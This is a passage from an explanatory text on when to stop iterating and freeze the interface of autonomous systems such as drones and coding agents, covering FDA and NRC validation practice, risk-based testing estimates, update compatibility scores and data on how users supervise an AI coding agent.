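A manufacturer that answers no to the third question can submit a written rationale instead of a new test. The fourth question is new in the final version and may let some manufacturers avoid a submission. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to ask for the results anyway in many cases, and manufacturers still have a general duty to validate their designs. This approach is useful for any team with a frozen interface because it ties the amount of retesting to what a change could affect, so a new menu colour would need less retesting than a new order of handover.

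Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, when they review nuclear control rooms. The third revision (2012) is still in use, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) cite it in the NRC's latest guidelines for reviewing interfaces. During design, a plant's developers compare options and test how people perform with them. Once they have resolved all the significant problems found in their design checks, they run an "integrated system validation", in which crews operate the complete control room in a simulator.

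The NRC is stricter than the FDA about independence. No one who has ever belonged to the design team may join the validation team. The operators must not work for the design organisation or have taken part in earlier evaluations, and the developers may not pick crews known to be good. These exclusions guard against the familiarity and loyalty to their own suggestions that can raise returning operators' ratings.

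The test operators should be new to the project but have practiced with the interface. The NRC wants them to train until their performance stops improving, since a plant's real crews will be well practiced. The FDA recommends a single attempt with a public defibrillator, because a bystander will get only one. A drone team should give its test pilots about as much practice as pilots will have in service. It may need two groups of test pilots if some pilots will fly the drone every day and others twice a year.

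Developers also have to say beforehand which measures decide whether the control room passes and which only help explain the result. If a crew fails on one of the deciding measures, the developers must resolve the problem before the NRC's reviewers can accept the design. They then usually repeat the kind of check that found the problem and look for new problems the solution may have caused. They also consider small faults together, because several in one part of the control room can add up to a serious one.

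The NRC wrote these procedures for large conventional reactors, and its *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) adapts them to new designs, some of which may run autonomously with few operators or none on site. Reviewers concentrate on the features that matter most for safety. Before deciding whether to leave a human factors activity out of the review, they ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They also try to balance formative and summative work, to check that the early analyses shaped the design and that the design then performed well in tests.

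None of these documents is legally binding, although the regulations behind them are. They also have a gap for autonomous systems, because the measures that the NRC lists for validation include plant performance, task performance, situation awareness and workload, but not trust. A control room could pass with a crew that accepts everything the automation proposes, if the automation is right in every scenario. A team validating an autonomous system should therefore include some wrong recommendations, and should set limits in advance on how many of these operators may accept and how many right ones they may reject.

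### Iterating where a mistake would cost most

A team can also freeze parts of an interface at different times. Oury and Ritter, in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems* (2021), a book for systems engineers, recommend the Risk-Driven Incremental Commitment Model. Designers study the technology, the users and the tasks, work out what is most likely to make the project fail, and spend their limited time and money on those risks. Boehm's Spiral Model, which the two mixed student teams followed, also starts from risk.

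For interface decisions, the idea leads to a simple estimate. The expected saving from testing a decision now is

saving = chance it is wrong × chance a test reveals this × extra cost of finding out later

The figures below are invented, with costs in days of work.

| Decision | Chance it is wrong | Chance a test reveals this | Extra cost later | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first when an alert sounds | 0.3 | 0.6 | 500 | 90 |
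| Which radar data reach the screen | 0.2 | 0.5 | 400 | 40 |
| Wording of the alert | 0.3 | 0.8 | 50 | 12 |
| Colour of the menu bar | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 |

If it takes 20 days to test each decision, the team should test the first two with pilots and settle the others from guidelines. The team might still test the wording in the same sessions with little extra effort. Without such an estimate, teams easily do the reverse, because colours are quick to change and everybody has an opinion about them.

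The estimates in the first column are the least reliable part of the table. Boeing's engineers would have estimated a low chance that pilots would fail to recognise and counter unwanted stabilizer movement. A team is worst at estimating the risk of assumptions it has not noticed making, so it needs a hazard analysis before it fills in the table. It should also test any decision that could kill someone, even if the chance of error looks small, unless it has strong evidence from service.

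Oury and Ritter cite Jones and Endsley's 1996 analysis of aviation errors. In about 75% of cases, the main failure was that operators did not perceive the information they needed. In about 20%, they misunderstood what they had perceived, and in fewer than 5% they misjudged what would happen next. These figures suggest that the first rounds of refinement should examine whether operators notice the necessary information. The pattern may well be different for autonomous systems. A drone pilot can hardly miss a blue route drawn across the map, but it is harder to judge whether the route is any good.

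A team can use the same approach to decide when to move from cheap tests to expensive ones. Hobbs and colleagues set criteria that a spacecraft's control software has to meet before it advances from simulation to tests with flight hardware. At the first stage, the software only has to be good enough to justify the cost of the next. Designers could set similar criteria for moving a pilot's screen from sketches to a desktop simulator to a full ground station, with fewer changes allowed at each stage.

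### The cost of change after release

Once operators are using an interface, changing it means revising the procedures, retraining the operators and repeating part of the validation. Operators have also built habits around the old version, some of which the designers never intended. A drone pilot, for instance, might have learned to judge a route's quality from how long the software takes to draw it, and a faster processor would remove that cue even if the display stayed the same. When a digital system replaces an older one, the NRC expects the developers to find out how people actually used the old system and to support those uses too.

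The timing of changes also matters. The NRC compares several ways to modernise a working plant, and the table shows three, each with a drawback for the people in the control room.

| Approach | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | Little disruption to operations | Displays become inconsistent, functions overlap, and training may be too thin for people to use the new parts well |
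| One large change | No confusing intermediate stage | The way people operate the plant may change a great deal at once |
| Several large changes | Staff can get used to the new displays on less critical systems first | Some tasks may need both old and new equipment, which invites errors |

Software companies tend to prefer many small changes because each one is cheap to release. Judging by the table, much of the burden falls on the operators. An organization that flies drones could reduce this burden by releasing minor improvements together once or twice a year, with a short course, while still correcting dangerous faults immediately.

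### Updates that break what users have learned

An update to the software behind the interface can also cause harm, even if it makes the software more accurate. People who work with an AI system learn when it tends to fail, and override it in those cases. If an updated system makes fewer errors overall but some in new situations, users will keep trusting it where it has become unreliable. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants earn points by deciding when to accept an AI system's recommendations. After an update of this kind, the human-AI teams did worse, even though the AI system was more accurate.

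Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the new version can still do everything the old one could. Suppose a drone's avoidance software handles 100 encounters, 80 with aircraft that broadcast their position and 20 with aircraft that only the radar can detect. The old version is right in all of the first group and none of the second. Pilots have learned this, so they accept every route in the first group and check every route in the second. The table compares two possible updates, using invented figures.

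| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with broadcasting aircraft (of 80) | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Right with radar-only aircraft (of 20) | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Compatibility | – | 0.875 | 1 |
| Bad routes that pilots accept by habit | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The two updates are equally accurate, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. With update A, however, pilots who keep their old habits accept ten bad routes, where they used to accept none, and needlessly check 18 good ones.

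Developers can make a new model more compatible with the old one by penalising it more heavily in training for errors in cases that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this usually involves a trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, since the constraint leaves less room for improvement in other cases. In safety-critical work, greater compatibility may be worth the loss of a point or two of accuracy.

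The score gives the same weight to every newly broken case, whether the result is a short detour or a collision. It also does not account for whether users had learned the old pattern. If pilots never worked out that the radar was the weak point, they have no habit for the update to break. A low score need not rule out an update if the interface can make the new weakness obvious, or if pilots can practise with the new version before they fly with it.

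Later researchers have applied the idea to language models. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues counted "negative flips", the cases that an old model got right and its successor gets wrong. Their training method reduced these flips by up to 40% when a system moved from one generation of Meta's Llama models to the next. This is good evidence that developers can make updates more compatible, but the study compared models' answers on test questions, so it doesn't show how much users would have benefited.

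### Software agents that change every few weeks

Software agents rarely have a frozen interface. Within a few months, the developer may replace the model, redesign the permission prompts and add new tools, often without giving users a course or a manual. Unlike drone makers, though, developers have a record of how very large numbers of people use the product.

Anthropic published data of this kind in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can approve each action separately or let the agent proceed without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does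 in response to one message.)

Experienced users' greater use of automatic approval suggests more trust, while their more frequent interruptions suggest less. Anthropic's explanation is that these users supervise differently. Instead of checking every step, they watch the work as it proceeds and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, and it resembles the shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control. But part of the increase in interruptions may occur simply because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

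The data cannot show what caused either trend. A person with 750 sessions has probably used several models and several versions of the interface. Later models may deserve more trust, and later interfaces may make automatic approval easier to find. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day removes that difference, but the experienced users are the people who liked the agent enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also give it different work.

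The figures also don't show whether users' trust is well calibrated. Automatic approval could be wise in a test project with backups but reckless in a live payment system. An interruption could prevent a disaster or spoil good work. To measure calibration, a developer would have to judge a sample of the agent's actions and count how many good and bad ones users let through.

A developer could separate the causes as a drone team would between rounds, by keeping the old permission prompt for a randomly chosen tenth of both new and experienced users and running the same model behind both versions. This should be much easier with thousands of users than with 20 pilots. The developer could also leave unchanged the parts of the interface that matter most in an emergency. Users can adapt to a new layout for the agent's plan, but the control that stops the agent should stay in the same place and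 work the same way through every update.

### A stopping rule

A team can decide whether to freeze the interface by answering four questions after each round. It should write down the thresholds before the first round, because after a year's work everyone will have reasons to want either another version or no more changes.

| Question | Freeze if | Continue if |
|---|---|---|
| What hazards remain? | No practical change to the interface would reduce a known risk of serious harm | Such a change exists |
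| How much did the last round gain? | Even an optimistic estimate of the next gain is worth less than another round | The likely gain is worth more |
| How do new operators perform? | They meet the targets, including those for accepting good advice and rejecting bad | Only returning operators meet them |
| What would retraining cost? | It would cost more than the change is likely to save | The change would repay it |

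The team should keep changing the interface if the answer to either the question about hazards or the one about new operators is unsatisfactory. If pilots still confuse two alerts and a collision could result, the team should continue even if the last round brought little improvement overall. The FDA similarly lets a medical device manufacturer leave a serious risk in place only if the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further and the device's benefits outweigh it. If the team cannot fix such a problem before the deadline, it can restrict the system's use, for example by keeping the drone out of airspace where many aircraft lack transponders.

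The team should measure the gain from each round by the harm from operators' errors, not by trust ratings, which can rise through familiarity alone. Suppose this harm falls from 56 units per 100 recommendations to 42, then 38, then 37. The last gain is only one unit, but with 20 pilots its 95% interval might run from −4 to +6. If a gain of six units would be well worth having, the team doesn't yet know enough to stop, and a larger test of the existing versions would be more useful than a new design. Several small gains in a row may also mean that the scenarios have become too easy, so the team should try the reserved ones before concluding that the interface is finished.

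Before release, a change to the interface requires little retraining because only the test pilots have learned it. After release, the time needed for retraining can easily determine whether a change is worthwhile. Suppose a new layout saves each pilot 30 seconds a shift, or 100 minutes over a year of 200 shifts. It would take 3.6 years to recover the time spent on a six-hour retraining course, and the team will probably have replaced the layout again by then. The same course would be well worth the time if the change prevented pilots from accepting a dangerous route.

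The team should also record what would make it reopen the design. Good reasons include an accident or near miss that the hazard analysis did not cover, a new group of operators, and a software update with low compatibility. A higher error rate in service than the team assumed is also a good reason, because it changes how readily pilots should accept the software's advice. A request from pilots for a tidier screen can usually wait for the next scheduled release.
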